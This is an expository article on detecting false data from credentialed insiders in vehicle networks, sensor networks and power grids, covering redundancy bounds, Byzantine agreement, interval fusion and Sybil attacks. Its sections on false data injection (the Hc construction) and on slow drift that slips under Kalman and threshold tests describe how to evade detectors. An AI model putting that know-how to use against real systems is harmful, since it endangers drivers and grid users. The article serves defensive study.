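# Insider attacks by credentialed autonomous agents and their detection by cross-checking redundant sensors

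## What a valid credential proves and what it leaves open

Connected vehicles, sensor networks, power grids, teams of robots and software agents act on reports from other machines. To keep strangers out, operators give each participant a credential, consisting of a key and a certificate, that lets it sign messages others will accept. An insider is a participant that holds valid credentials and sends false data, whether its owner, malware or a thief controls it. An insider's messages pass every cryptographic check. A receiver can still cross-check a report by comparing it with another source's observation of the same thing. This requires redundancy, meaning more sources for a quantity than are needed to measure it once. Most research on the problem deals with road vehicles.

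Suppose a car rounds a bend and broadcasts a warning that a vehicle is stopped in the lane. The car's certificate is valid and the warning is correctly signed, but the lane is empty. Drivers still approaching the bend cannot see around it, so they must either brake, possibly for nothing, or ignore what may be a real obstacle. Such warnings are ordinary. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS Station* (2026), a set of security requirements for cars' communication units written by an association of carmakers and suppliers, lists stationary vehicles among the hazards that these units may help to announce.

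### Secrecy, origin and truth

A hazard warning helps only if every car nearby can read it, so there is no reason to keep it secret. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) explains that confidentiality is therefore not a major requirement in road traffic, and that the standards concentrate on signatures rather than encryption. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium likewise asks for integrity and authenticity for warnings and status data, and adds secrecy for a car's exchanges with the authorities that issue its certificates.

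The sender computes a signature from the message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check succeeds if the signer had the private key and nobody has altered the message since. It uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so its result is the same whether or not the lane is empty. A certificate, an authority's signed statement about the public key, adds that the key belongs to an authorised participant. A timestamp in the message guards against replay, the rebroadcast of an old message. Neither the certificate nor the timestamp shows whether the message's claim about the lane is true.

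The survey by van der Heijden and colleagues classifies attackers by their access to the system. An outsider has no valid credential, so receivers discard its messages, although it can still jam the radio channel. An insider has a valid credential, so receivers accept what it sends. In one of the survey's examples, a driver invents a traffic jam to have the road to himself. In another, a false report of hard braking could cause collisions in a platoon of cars that follow one another closely under automatic control. *Local misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of attacker external and internal, and lists false hazard warnings among the things that a valid certificate does not prevent.

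### From the sensor to the receiver

In a car working as intended, a camera or radar detects an object, and a satellite receiver supplies position and time. The readings travel over the car's internal network to application software, which turns them into a warning. The communication unit passes the finished message to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant chip that holds the private key, and the chip returns a signature. The radio then broadcasts the message and signature, typically over 100 to 500 metres. The receiving device checks the certificate and the signature before its software acts on the content.

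Changing a message after the chip has signed it breaks the signature, but everything before that point is open to manipulation. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention a laser pointer that disrupts a nearby car's cameras, false readings that an attacker injects into the internal network, and altered software that composes any message its author wants. The chip signs the resulting message in each case because it receives only finished messages and has nothing to compare them with.

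The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium requires secure start-up, regular self-checks and authenticated updates for the communication unit, which make it harder to install altered software there. But it sets no security requirements for the application that composes the warnings, which may run elsewhere in the car. It also assumes that the sensor data reaching the unit are reliable unless optional checks cover them. That assumption defines what a certified product has to do, but it gives the driver behind the bend no evidence about the sensors in the car ahead.

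| Origin of the false warning | Where it enters | What tamper-resistant key storage changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner tampers with the car | Application software or internal network | The owner cannot easily copy the key to other devices, but the car still signs |
| Malware in the car | Application software or internal network | The malware can request signatures only while it controls the car |
| Thief copies the key | Any device the thief chooses | Blocks this route or makes it much harder |
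| Someone deceives a sensor | Sensor | Nothing |
| Honest fault | Sensor or software | Nothing |

The third row gives the reason for having the chip. If the key is stored on an ordinary disk or flash memory, anyone with physical access to a car, or to an old communication unit, can extract it and use it elsewhere to sign any message. Van der Heijden and colleagues consider running all of a car's software on trusted hardware. They expect this to be expensive, because the hardware would have to be more powerful, and to slow updates, because someone would have to certify every application. Running all the software on trusted hardware would also leave the sensors exposed.

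A car with a deceived sensor becomes an insider even though its owner has done nothing wrong. The last row of the table covers a car that sends false data though nobody is attacking it. Its radar may mistake an echo from a guard rail for a stopped vehicle, and the resulting warning can match the liar's word for word, with an equally valid signature. In *Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks*, a short paper that preceded the survey, Van der Heijden, Dietzel and Kargl concede that a receiver cannot always separate malice from faulty hardware, and argue that the countermeasures should often be the same. 5GAA (2022), an industry association for connected cars, accordingly defines misbehaviour as the wilful or inadvertent transmission of incorrect data. That definition is sensible for a driver who must decide whether to brake, but it hides a difference that matters when testing a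 detector, because an attacker can study the detector's thresholds and deliberately send values just inside them, while a broken radar's errors are not chosen to avoid detection.

### Certificates, pseudonyms and messages

If a car attached one permanent certificate to every message, anyone with a few radio receivers could record where it went. Cars therefore hold two kinds of certificate. In the European system, a long-term enrolment credential identifies the car to the authorities, which issue the car short-lived certificates called authorization tickets or pseudonyms. The car signs its traffic messages with these and changes them from time to time. To save bandwidth, most messages carry only a short digest of the certificate, as Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues describe, and a receiver can ask for the full version.

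Pseudonyms protect drivers but make detection harder. When the car that lied about the bend switches to a new pseudonym, receivers lose its record unless they can link the two pseudonyms through the car's movements. A car that holds several valid pseudonyms at once can also pose as several participants, which is called a Sybil attack. Two or three other cars then appear to confirm the invented obstacle. How easily this works depends on how authorities issue the certificates. Van der Heijden and colleagues contrast a US design that issues pseudonyms in bulk with European proposals that issue them on demand, whose proponents claim better protection against Sybil attacks. Many detection schemes assume that an attacker has only a few pseudonyms, usually one to three per vehicle.

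The studies use four types of message. In Europe, each car periodically broadcasts a Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) with its position, speed, heading and size. After an event such as an accident or sudden braking, it sends a Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), which other cars can forward to the area concerned. The warning about the stopped vehicle is a DENM. US standards combine the two in the Basic Safety Message (BSM). The first part of a BSM carries the periodic status, and a car adds the second part only when an event occurs.

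A Collective Perception Message (CPM) lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected, such as a pedestrian whom other cars cannot see. It is one form of shared perception, the exchange of sensor data, features or detected objects between vehicles, which papers also call collaborative, collective or cooperative perception. An insider can lie about itself in a CAM, and shared perception also lets it lie about the objects around it. It can report a fabricated object, which does not exist, or send data that makes the receiver miss a real one, called a removed object. Work on misbehavior detection started later for CPMs than for CAMs. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2* (2020), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has an annex on CPMs with an attack model and an initial list of open issues.

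### Checks on content

Ordinary intrusion detection sorts traffic into benign and malicious by looking for known attack patterns, unusual traffic or departures from a protocol's specification. It would find little to flag in the false warning, because the format is right, the sender has permission, and one DENM is a normal amount of traffic. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe misbehaviour detection as sorting messages into correct and incorrect, where correct means that the content matches the real world. This would be impractical on the general internet, with its encrypted traffic and many protocols, but vehicles exchange a few standard, unencrypted messages about physical things that obey physical laws. *Misbehavior Detection and Prevention in Connected, Automated Driving* (Kargl, 2021) accordingly treats the problem of a valid vehicle that injects incorrect data as separate from that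 of admitting only valid vehicles.

The checks fall into four families, according to what the receiver compares the report with.

A receiver can check a single message on its own and reject a speed of 700 km/h, a position off the road, or a sender that claims to be far beyond radio range. Such plausibility checks test a report against physical limits, a map or the sender's earlier reports, and they are quick because the receiver needs no outside help. The liar at the bend passes such a check by choosing a point on the map where a car could well have stopped. Tight limits also risk rejecting true reports, as van der Heijden and colleagues warn in their short paper, because these networks are partly meant to announce rare events, which look like outliers.

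A receiver can also compare successive messages from one sender. If two CAMs sent one second apart give positions 60 metres apart, the stated speed should be near 60 metres per second, and a lower figure is suspicious. Several schemes in the survey use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the earlier ones, allows for measurement error, and corrects itself with each new message. Suppose the car at the bend claims to be the stopped vehicle itself. Its CAMs should then show it slowing down and stopping. This can expose an attacker who forgets to falsify the CAMs, but a careful one will make them match the claim. If the car claims only to have seen another vehicle, its CAMs need only show that it passed the place.

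The receiver's own sensors provide more reliable evidence because the sender does not control them. Radar or a camera can confirm that a car is where it claims to be. A radio signal's strength, direction and travel time also carry information about where it came from, although van der Heijden and colleagues report very high measurement errors outside controlled environments. At the bend, neither kind of check helps much in time. The hill or hedge that makes the warning valuable also blocks the camera, and the radio signal's origin can help locate only the car that sent the warning, not the vehicle it describes.

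The remaining check is to compare the report with messages from other senders. If the CAMs from an oncoming car trace a path straight through the supposed obstacle, one of the two reports is wrong. Bißmeyer and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, built a detector on the principle that two vehicles cannot occupy the same space. The receiver draws a rectangle around each reported position, enlarged to allow for satellite positioning errors, and looks for overlaps. Yan and colleagues let a car ask oncoming vehicles to confirm what lies outside its line of sight, and assume that 85 per cent of vehicles are honest. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because the comparison is useful only if the other sender is independent, meaning that the attacker does not control it and it does not share the first sender's faults. A proof also has to specify how many independent senders are enough.

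Van der Heijden and colleagues group these methods differently. They call tests of a single sender's messages plausibility checks and comparisons between senders consistency checks, and class both as data-centric detection. Node-centric detection assesses the sender. It may count how often a car transmits, or keep a trust score, a running estimate from 0 to 1 of how reliable a sender or a reported object is. A trust score usually depends on the content checks, so their errors affect it too, and it reacts slowly when a car with a good record starts sending false data. Its advantage is that it identifies a suspect, which a receiver can report to a misbehaviour authority, the central body that collects such reports and can start revoking certificates. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) specifies the reporting service.

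The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's profile acknowledges that authentication cannot expose a genuine but corrupted station, but it makes plausibility and consistency checks optional. The optional package doesn't require any particular test because, according to the profile, there is no globally agreed list and exact limits, such as a maximum accepted speed, invite dispute. The profile instead recommends possible tests, including checks for overlapping vehicles and for a U-turn at 100 km/h.

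### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector does. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags. With TP for flagged attacks, FN for missed attacks, FP for flagged honest cases and TN for honest cases that pass:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

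false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

A stricter limit on accepted speeds catches more false reports, but it also rejects more honest reports from drivers who really are speeding. Van der Heijden and colleagues list the choice of thresholds among the field's open problems.

Even a low false-positive rate can ruin a warning system when false warnings are rare. If 10 of 10,000 stopped-vehicle warnings are false, a detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate flags 9 of the false warnings and about 100 of the genuine ones. More than nine in ten flags are then mistakes, each of which may hide a real obstacle. If half the warnings in a test set are false, only about one in ninety of the same detector's flags is wrong. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues report precision, the share of flags that are right, alongside the detection rate. Precision depends heavily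 on how common attacks are in the test data, so it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a road where nearly everyone is honest.

A detector's measured performance also depends on what the study counts. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of individual CAMs will, if its errors are independent, flag 63 per cent of honest cars at least once within a hundred CAMs. Flagging a car with a broken satellite receiver is a success if the study counts incorrect data, but a false positive if it counts attackers.

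## Proofs about how many independent sources are needed

Suppose several cars have just driven round the bend, and each reports whether a vehicle is stopped in the lane. Let n be the number of sources reporting on the same thing, and f the largest number that may be lying. The liars may collude and send the same false value. Assume for now that every honest source reports the true value exactly, and that the receiver knows n and f but not which sources are lying.

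Suppose up to f of n sources may be lying. If n equals f, every source could be lying, and they could all report the same false value. If n is at least f + 1, at least one source is honest and will contradict any false value, so a value on which all the sources agree must be true. Detecting a lie therefore takes two sources when one may be lying, and three when two may be. A receiver with only one source, which may be lying, has nothing to compare the report with and can only judge it on its own merits.

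A conflict between two sources shows that one is wrong, but not which one. Suppose one car reports a stopped vehicle and another reports a clear lane. Either the lane is blocked and the second car is lying, or the lane is clear and the first car is lying. The receiver gets the same two messages in both cases, so any rule it follows will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them. To be safe, the receiver could brake whenever reports conflict, but then a single lying car could stop traffic at will.

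Acting against the accused party is no safer. *Secure Multidimensional Queries in Tiered Sensor Networks* (Yu, Lu and Kuo, 2009) studies networks in which small sensors send their readings to a storage node, which answers the operator's queries. In what the paper calls a false-incrimination attack, compromised sensors can falsely claim that an honest storage node dropped their data, and the operator then revokes that node.

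The receiver can be sure of recovering the true value by majority vote only if n is at least 2f + 1. At least f + 1 sources are then honest and at most f lie, so the honest sources win the vote, for example by two to one when one of three sources lies. With only 2f sources, f false reports can match f honest ones. The receiver would get the same messages if the two groups swapped roles, so it can't tell which group is honest. The two cars that disagree about the lane are the smallest example, with f = 1.

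By the same argument, a driver can act once f + 1 sources report the same value, without waiting for the rest. At least one of those sources is honest, so the value must be true. If at most two cars may be lying, three matching warnings are enough. Having 2f + 1 sources guarantees that the true value will get f + 1 supporters whatever the liars do. With fewer sources, it will get that many only if some of the potential liars tell the truth.

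The practical difficulty is choosing f. Yan and colleagues assume that 85 per cent of vehicles are honest, but this does not fix f for the three cars near the bend. If each car has an independent 15 per cent chance of lying, at least two out of three will lie about 6 per cent of the time, and at least three out of five about 2.7 per cent of the time. This calculation does not cover an attacker who brings two accomplices to the bend, because those cars are not a random draw from the fleet.

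### Agreement among several receivers

The discussion so far has assumed that one receiver collects all the reports. Cars in a platoon have to brake together, so they must act on the same reports. But a liar can tell one car that the lane is blocked and another that it is clear. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem in terms of generals, some of whom are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

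Three generals who exchange unsigned messages cannot reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. If the commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages, so he attacks in that case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys his order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and cite a rigorous proof published earlier.

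With m traitors, the same problem needs at least 3m + 1 generals. To see why, suppose that a method worked for only 3m. Three generals could then each simulate m of them. A single traitor among the three would control at most m simulated generals, which the method can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. That is impossible, so no such method exists. The bound stays the same even if the lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

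Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, who tell one another what they received, and each lieutenant takes the majority of the three values. This takes nine messages. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each of the other two still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, all three lieutenants still end up with the same three values, so the same rule gives them the same decision. Tolerating two traitors among seven generals requires another round of relaying and 156 messages in total.

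The count is higher than 2f + 1 because the lieutenants depend on one another to learn what the commander told the rest, and a traitor can lie about that as well. Signatures prevent this second lie if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or change a signed order unnoticed. Three generals can then handle one traitor. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants forward the signed orders to each other, see that he is a traitor, and apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. The method works with any number of traitors, although with m traitors and fewer than m + 2 generals the problem is trivial, because at most one general is loyal and he has nobody to agree with.

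| Possible liars | Expose a conflict | Recover the value by majority | Agree using unsigned messages | Agree using signed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| f | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | f + 2 |

With two or more liars, signed agreement takes fewer participants than recovering a true value, because the participants only have to agree on what the commander ordered, and the order may rest on a falsehood. An insider at the bend can sign a false warning and send the same message to every car in the platoon. The cars will then agree on the warning and all brake for an empty lane. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss real computers. A faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their methods guarantee only that all the working processors use the same value. For important inputs, they recommend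 several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. A platoon likewise needs enough independent observations of the lane as well as a way to agree on them.

### Noisy readings

Working sensors rarely give identical numbers, so a receiver that looks for exact matches may find no majority. In 1990 Keith Marzullo proposed that each sensor report an interval, which contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The receiver therefore finds every point that lies in at least n − f intervals and takes the shortest interval that spans all those points, which must contain the true value.

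Suppose four sensors locate the stopped vehicle, in metres beyond a marker post, and at most one of them is wrong:

| Sensor | Reported interval |
|---|---|
| A | 48 to 54 |
| B | 50 to 56 |
| C | 51 to 57 |
| D | 55 to 61 |

The receiver looks for points that three intervals share. A, B and C share 51 to 54, while B, C and D share 55 to 56, so the fused interval runs from 51 to 56. If D is lying, it has widened the result from three metres to five. The receiver cannot tell whether A or D is wrong, but the fused interval contains the true value either way. D could do this only by staying close to the others. If it had reported 70 to 76, it would have overlapped none of them, the result would have been 51 to 54, and the receiver would have known that D was wrong.

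How wide liars can make the fused interval depends on f. Each end of the fused interval lies in at least n − f of the n reported intervals, so at least n − 2f of them must contain both ends. If f is less than n/2, at least one reported interval therefore covers the whole fused interval and limits its width, though that reported interval may be a liar's. If f is less than n/3, then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of the covering intervals is correct, and the fused interval is no wider than a working sensor's own interval. Once f reaches n/2, its width has no limit. Two liars among four sensors can both report intervals containing a point a kilometre away, and the receiver has to include that point because two intervals contain it.

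With five sensors, the stricter condition allows one dishonest sensor, and only the weaker condition allows two. Suppose three honest sensors report intervals of 50 to 56, 51 to 57 and 52 to 58 metres, and two dishonest sensors both report 40 to 70. Every point inside any honest interval then lies in at least three of the five intervals, so the fused result runs from 50 to 58 metres, which is two metres wider than any honest interval. A receiver that is given the accuracy of its sensors can reject the 30-metre intervals and limit the damage.

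Many systems combine readings into a single figure, often the mean. David Wagner's 2004 work on resilient aggregation in sensor networks explains why using the mean is dangerous. Suppose five sensors measure traffic speed as 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 km/h. The mean and the median are both 50. If the last sensor falsely reports 552 instead, the mean jumps to 150 and the median stays at 50. Changing one of n readings by d moves the mean by d/n, so a single false reading can move the mean by any amount.

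The median resists false readings because, with an odd number of readings, more than half are at or above it and more than half are at or below it. If the liars are a minority, each of these groups includes at least one honest reading, so the median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings. It can still shift a little. If the liar had replaced the 48 with 552, the median would have moved to 51. The argument also requires all the sensors to observe the same quantity. If one thermometer in a forest is next to a fire and the other four are not, the median discards the only reading that shows the fire.

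### Endorsements from other witnesses

Statistical en-route filtering, which Fan Ye and colleagues published in 2004, is a scheme for battery-powered sensors that relay one another's reports to a base station. Each sensor holds secret keys from one of several groups. Sensors that observe the same event each add a message authentication code, a short checksum that only someone with the key can compute. Relays forward a report only if it carries T codes from T different key groups, so an attacker with keys from fewer groups has to forge the rest. A relay that holds the key for a forged code detects the forgery and drops the report. The base station, which has all the keys, checks whatever gets through. If each relay has a one-in-ten chance of catching a forgery, ten relays will catch it 65 per cent of the time, which saves later relays the energy of forwarding it.

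The threshold T must be at least f + 1, or the f compromised sensors could endorse an event they made up. A real event must also have T honest witnesses, because the compromised sensors may stay silent. Together these conditions again require 2f + 1 sensors near the event. The same approach could work on roads, with a car collecting signed endorsements from other witnesses before anyone acts on its warning, but a real hazard on a quiet road may have only one witness.

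Sen (2010), in *An Efficient Security Mechanism for High-Integrity Wireless Sensor Networks*, doubts that such thresholds work well in practice, because the number the designer chose may differ greatly from the number of nodes an attacker captures. He describes a scheme with t observers as safe with up to t compromised nodes, but the limit is t − 1, since t compromised nodes can supply all the observations themselves. His broader objection still holds, because the proofs assume that the attacker controls at most f nodes, and a defender cannot tell from the reports when the attacker has exceeded that number.

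### Sensors that measure different things

A receiver often has no two sensors that measure the same quantity, but it may know how the quantities are related, as when a car's successive positions check its stated speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, work out how much of this indirect redundancy a system needs. They model a system whose state x, a list of n numbers, changes in discrete steps, while p sensors produce the readings y:

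x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves, and C describes how the sensors respond to it. The vector e(t) holds the attacker's changes, which are zero for unattacked sensors and may take any value for attacked ones. The attacker controls the same set of up to q sensors throughout. The receiver is given A and C and tries to recover the starting state.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that it can do so exactly when every difference between two states changes the readings of more than 2q sensors during the observation period. Equivalently, removing any 2q sensors must leave enough to determine the state. If only 2q sensors respond to some difference, the attacker can take over half of them and make them report the other state. The sensors that could distinguish the two states are then evenly split, as with the two cars that disagree about the lane. For detection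 alone, more than q sensors have to respond to each difference, by the same argument that gave f + 1.

The number of attacked sensors a receiver can tolerate therefore depends on how many sensors respond to a given error, and the total number can mislead. Suppose a car moving at constant speed has two position sensors and three speedometers. If its true position is ten metres further on, both position sensors respond but no speedometer does. An attacker who controls one position sensor can then create a conflict that the receiver cannot resolve, even though the car has five sensors. With three position sensors and no speedometer, the receiver can tolerate one attacked sensor, because all three respond to an error in position and, over two or more time steps, to an error in speed.

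The number of correctable attacks is always below p/2, and for almost all choices of A and C it is the largest whole number below p/2. Real systems can be exceptions because they are designed for a purpose. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a standard test model of a power network with 35 sensors, of which 34 measure power injections and flows and one measures a generator's rotor angle. They did not let the simulated attacker tamper with the angle sensor, because without it the state cannot be recovered. Power flows depend on differences between angles, so the other 34 readings stay the same if every angle shifts by an equal amount.

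To recover the state, the receiver can look for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the data. The paper proves that this gives the right answer whenever any method can. The search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, so the paper replaces it with a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. In tests on a randomly chosen system with 20 sensors and 25 state variables, this version recovered every starting state tried with up to five attacked sensors. The theoretical limit for almost every such system is nine. The guarantees assume noiseless readings and an exact linear model, and a car on a wet road will have neither.

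### False readings that fit the model

Power grid operators already cross-check their meters in this way. A control centre has m meter readings z and wants to estimate n state variables x, mainly the voltage angles at different points in the grid. In the simplified linear model, which engineers call the DC model, z = Hx + e. The matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is ordinary measurement error. The centre computes the best-fitting estimate

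x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, the length of the vector z − Hx̂, which measures how badly the readings fit the estimate. A residual above a threshold triggers an alarm.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can avoid the alarm. Let the attacker pick any error c that it wants in the estimate, and add a = Hc to the readings. Putting z + Hc into the formula gives

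(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual vector is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the original residual vector, so the false readings pass whenever the original ones would have. The estimate has moved by c, which the attacker can make as large as they like.

For example, suppose a grid has three points joined in a triangle, with the angle at one point set to zero and the angles at the other two, x₁ and x₂, unknown. In suitable units, three meters read x₁, x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. If the true angles are 5 and 3, the meters read 5, 3 and 2. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 8, the readings conflict, because 8 − 3 is not 2. The operator can detect the error but cannot locate it, since any one of the three readings could be the wrong one. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 5, the readings 8, 3 and 5 are consistent, and the operator accepts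 8 as the value of x₁.

Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always carry out such an attack. That number is two in the triangle and 824 in their largest test system, a standard model with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. The attacker usually needs far fewer. In trials with randomly chosen meters on that system, the chance of success rose steeply once the attacker held 20 per cent of the meters, and success was close to certain at 40 per cent. An attacker that can choose its meters needs only four at the weakest point, and the paper's search found a suitable set in about 110 milliseconds. Injecting a specific error into one chosen variable took ten meters in most cases.

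The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and must alter the readings before the control centre uses them. But Liu and colleagues point out that maps of the North American grid are commercially available, and they consider it careless to assume that attackers can never learn the layout. Their proof applies to the linear model, which only approximates the equations that govern a real grid.

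*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that the operator can detect attacks of the form Hc if and only if a set of basic measurements is protected. A basic set consists of n meters that together determine the whole state. If the attacker cannot alter them, Hc must be zero at each of those meters, which forces c to be zero. If the protected meters leave part of the state undetermined, the attacker can choose a nonzero c that leaves the protected readings unchanged. The operator has to protect any two of the three meters in the triangle, and 299 of the 1,122 in the largest test system. The meters themselves must be protected, because encrypting the link to the control centre doesn't help once an attacker has opened a meter.

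### Choosing the explanation with the fewest liars

Networks of cars have no fixed matrix H, since the cars within range change from minute to minute. The patent application *Method and apparatus for detecting and correcting malicious data* (Golle, Greene and colleagues, 2006) applies similar reasoning to these changing networks. Each car has a model of what is possible, with rules such as that two cars cannot occupy the same space, or that cars within radio range should have detected each other. When reports conflict, the car lists the explanations that fit the model, including ones in which some senders lie, and accepts the one with the best score. The simplest scoring rule gives the best score to the explanation with the fewest liars.

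Suppose one car reports a vehicle stopped beyond the bend, and two others report having just driven through that spot. Either the first car lied or the other two did. The rule accepts the explanation with fewer liars, so it rejects the warning. Fawzi and colleagues apply the same principle when they search for the smallest set of attacked sensors. Their proof shows that this is safe when few enough sources lie and enough honest sources respond to any error.

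The rule fails when the liars outnumber the honest witnesses. If two accomplices confirm the first car's report of a stopped vehicle, the true explanation requires three liars and the false one only two, so the receiver accepts the warning and labels two honest drivers as attackers. The rule assumes that large conspiracies are rare, which is reasonable when the attackers are drivers who want a clear road, but less so when a group organises an attack on a particular junction.

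It can also fail when nobody is lying. A vehicle may have broken down seconds after the other two cars passed, so that only one driver saw the hazard. If the model accounts for the delay, the best explanation has no liars. Otherwise, the receiver has to classify someone as a liar, and it will choose the driver who saw the hazard.

### When several sources count as one

All these results assume that each source can go wrong separately. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows how easily a Sybil attack breaks this assumption in computer networks that rely on redundancy. It argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

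According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that can eliminate Sybil attacks, and it works only if each participant gets exactly one identity. Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. Vehicle networks have a certifying authority, but they deliberately break the one-identity rule by giving each car several pseudonyms. If one attacker can use three pseudonyms at once, the receiver has to set f, the number of identities that may send false reports, to 3. Recovering the truth by majority then takes seven identities, at least four of them belonging to different honest cars. If the receiver can trace the three pseudonyms to one radio, it can set f back to 1.

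Shared faults have the same effect without any attacker. Three cars of the same model, with the same radar and software, may all mistake an echo from the guard rail for a stopped vehicle. Suppose each of three sources is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. If half of each source's errors come from a fault that affects all three together, the majority is wrong in about 5.8 per cent of cases, and adding more sources of the same kind cannot bring that below 5 per cent. A vote among software agents has the same problem if their language models make correlated errors.

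Repeated reports can also inflate the count. If one car sends a warning and three others repeat it without having seen the lane, the receiver has four valid signatures but only one observation. To use any of the formulas above, the receiver has to set f to the number of reports that a single attack or fault could falsify at once. That number depends on who owns the cars, which parts and software they share, and where each report originated. A certificate designed to hide the driver's identity reveals little of this.

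## Judging a report that no second source can confirm

On a quiet road, only one car may have passed the bend, so its warning is the only evidence about the lane. Suppose an honest driver reports a vehicle that really has stopped there. If the lane were empty, a liar could send exactly the same message, so any test that uses only the message must give the same result in both cases. If it flags a quarter of such lies, it also flags a quarter of the true warnings they imitate. For a perfect imitation, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold.

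A longer series of messages doesn't help if the liar can invent the whole series. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, show this for a controller that observes a machine through a single sensor. Let x be the true state, such as the temperature of a tank, and u the control signal, such as the heater setting:

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t+1)

Here a and b are known constants, and w is a random disturbance. A lying sensor that knows the controller's rule can work out u, because the controller sets u from the sensor's own reports. It then draws random numbers w′ from the same distribution as w and reports

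z(t+1) = az(t) + bu(t) + w′(t+1)

The sensor can send false reports without measuring the tank. An honest sensor would have sent the same reports if the disturbances had been w′, so the controller cannot detect the deception, however long it monitors the reports.

A receiver can reject a report that is physically impossible, but to catch a lie that is physically possible, it needs evidence that the sender did not supply and could not predict.

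### Predictions from earlier reports

The simplest tests need only the message and what the receiver already has. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl published *VeReMi* (2018), a dataset of simulated attacks, with an evaluation of several such tests. One rejects a sender whose claimed position is beyond the expected radio range, and another compares a car's change of position with its stated speed. These tests give an answer almost at once, and a malicious neighbour cannot influence it by falsely accusing an honest sender.

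A car's first message can also be suspicious. Cars normally come into contact at the edge of radio range, so a sender that first appears 30 metres ahead may not exist. But a real car leaving an underground garage would also first appear at close range. Radio range also varies with the surroundings, so fixed distance limits raise more false alarms or miss more attacks, according to *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019). In its scheme, each car learns the distances at which its neighbours usually appear.

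One failed test is weak evidence. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), it most likely does not establish misbehaviour, and a detector should look for a pattern of failures over time. To do that, the receiver can predict each report from the one before and keep track of the errors. If a car reports position p and speed v every T seconds, the difference between the new position and the predicted one is

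r(k) = p(k) − [p(k−1) + v(k−1)T]

Engineers call r(k) the innovation. For truthful reports, it scatters around zero because of measurement error and changes of speed. A receiver that checks each innovation separately must allow for the largest value a truthful report can produce. With one report a second, a car braking at 8 m/s² is 4 metres short of its predicted position by the next report, so a tolerance below 4 metres would flag truthful reports during emergency braking.

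The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small errors that point the same way:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − b), starting from S(0) = 0

The receiver raises an alarm when S(k) reaches a threshold h. The allowance b absorbs ordinary errors. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from going negative during a long run of honest reports, which would delay the alarm if the sender later began to lie. A second sum, with −r(k) in place of r(k), catches errors in the other direction.

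Suppose a car travels at a steady 20 m/s and reports its speed correctly, but adds a position error that grows by 0.1 metres every second. Each prediction starts from the previous report, which already contains the earlier error, so every innovation is only 0.1 metres, far below the 4-metre tolerance. After a minute, the reported position is wrong by 6 metres. A Kalman filter has the same weakness because it adjusts its estimate towards each new report and so follows the drift.

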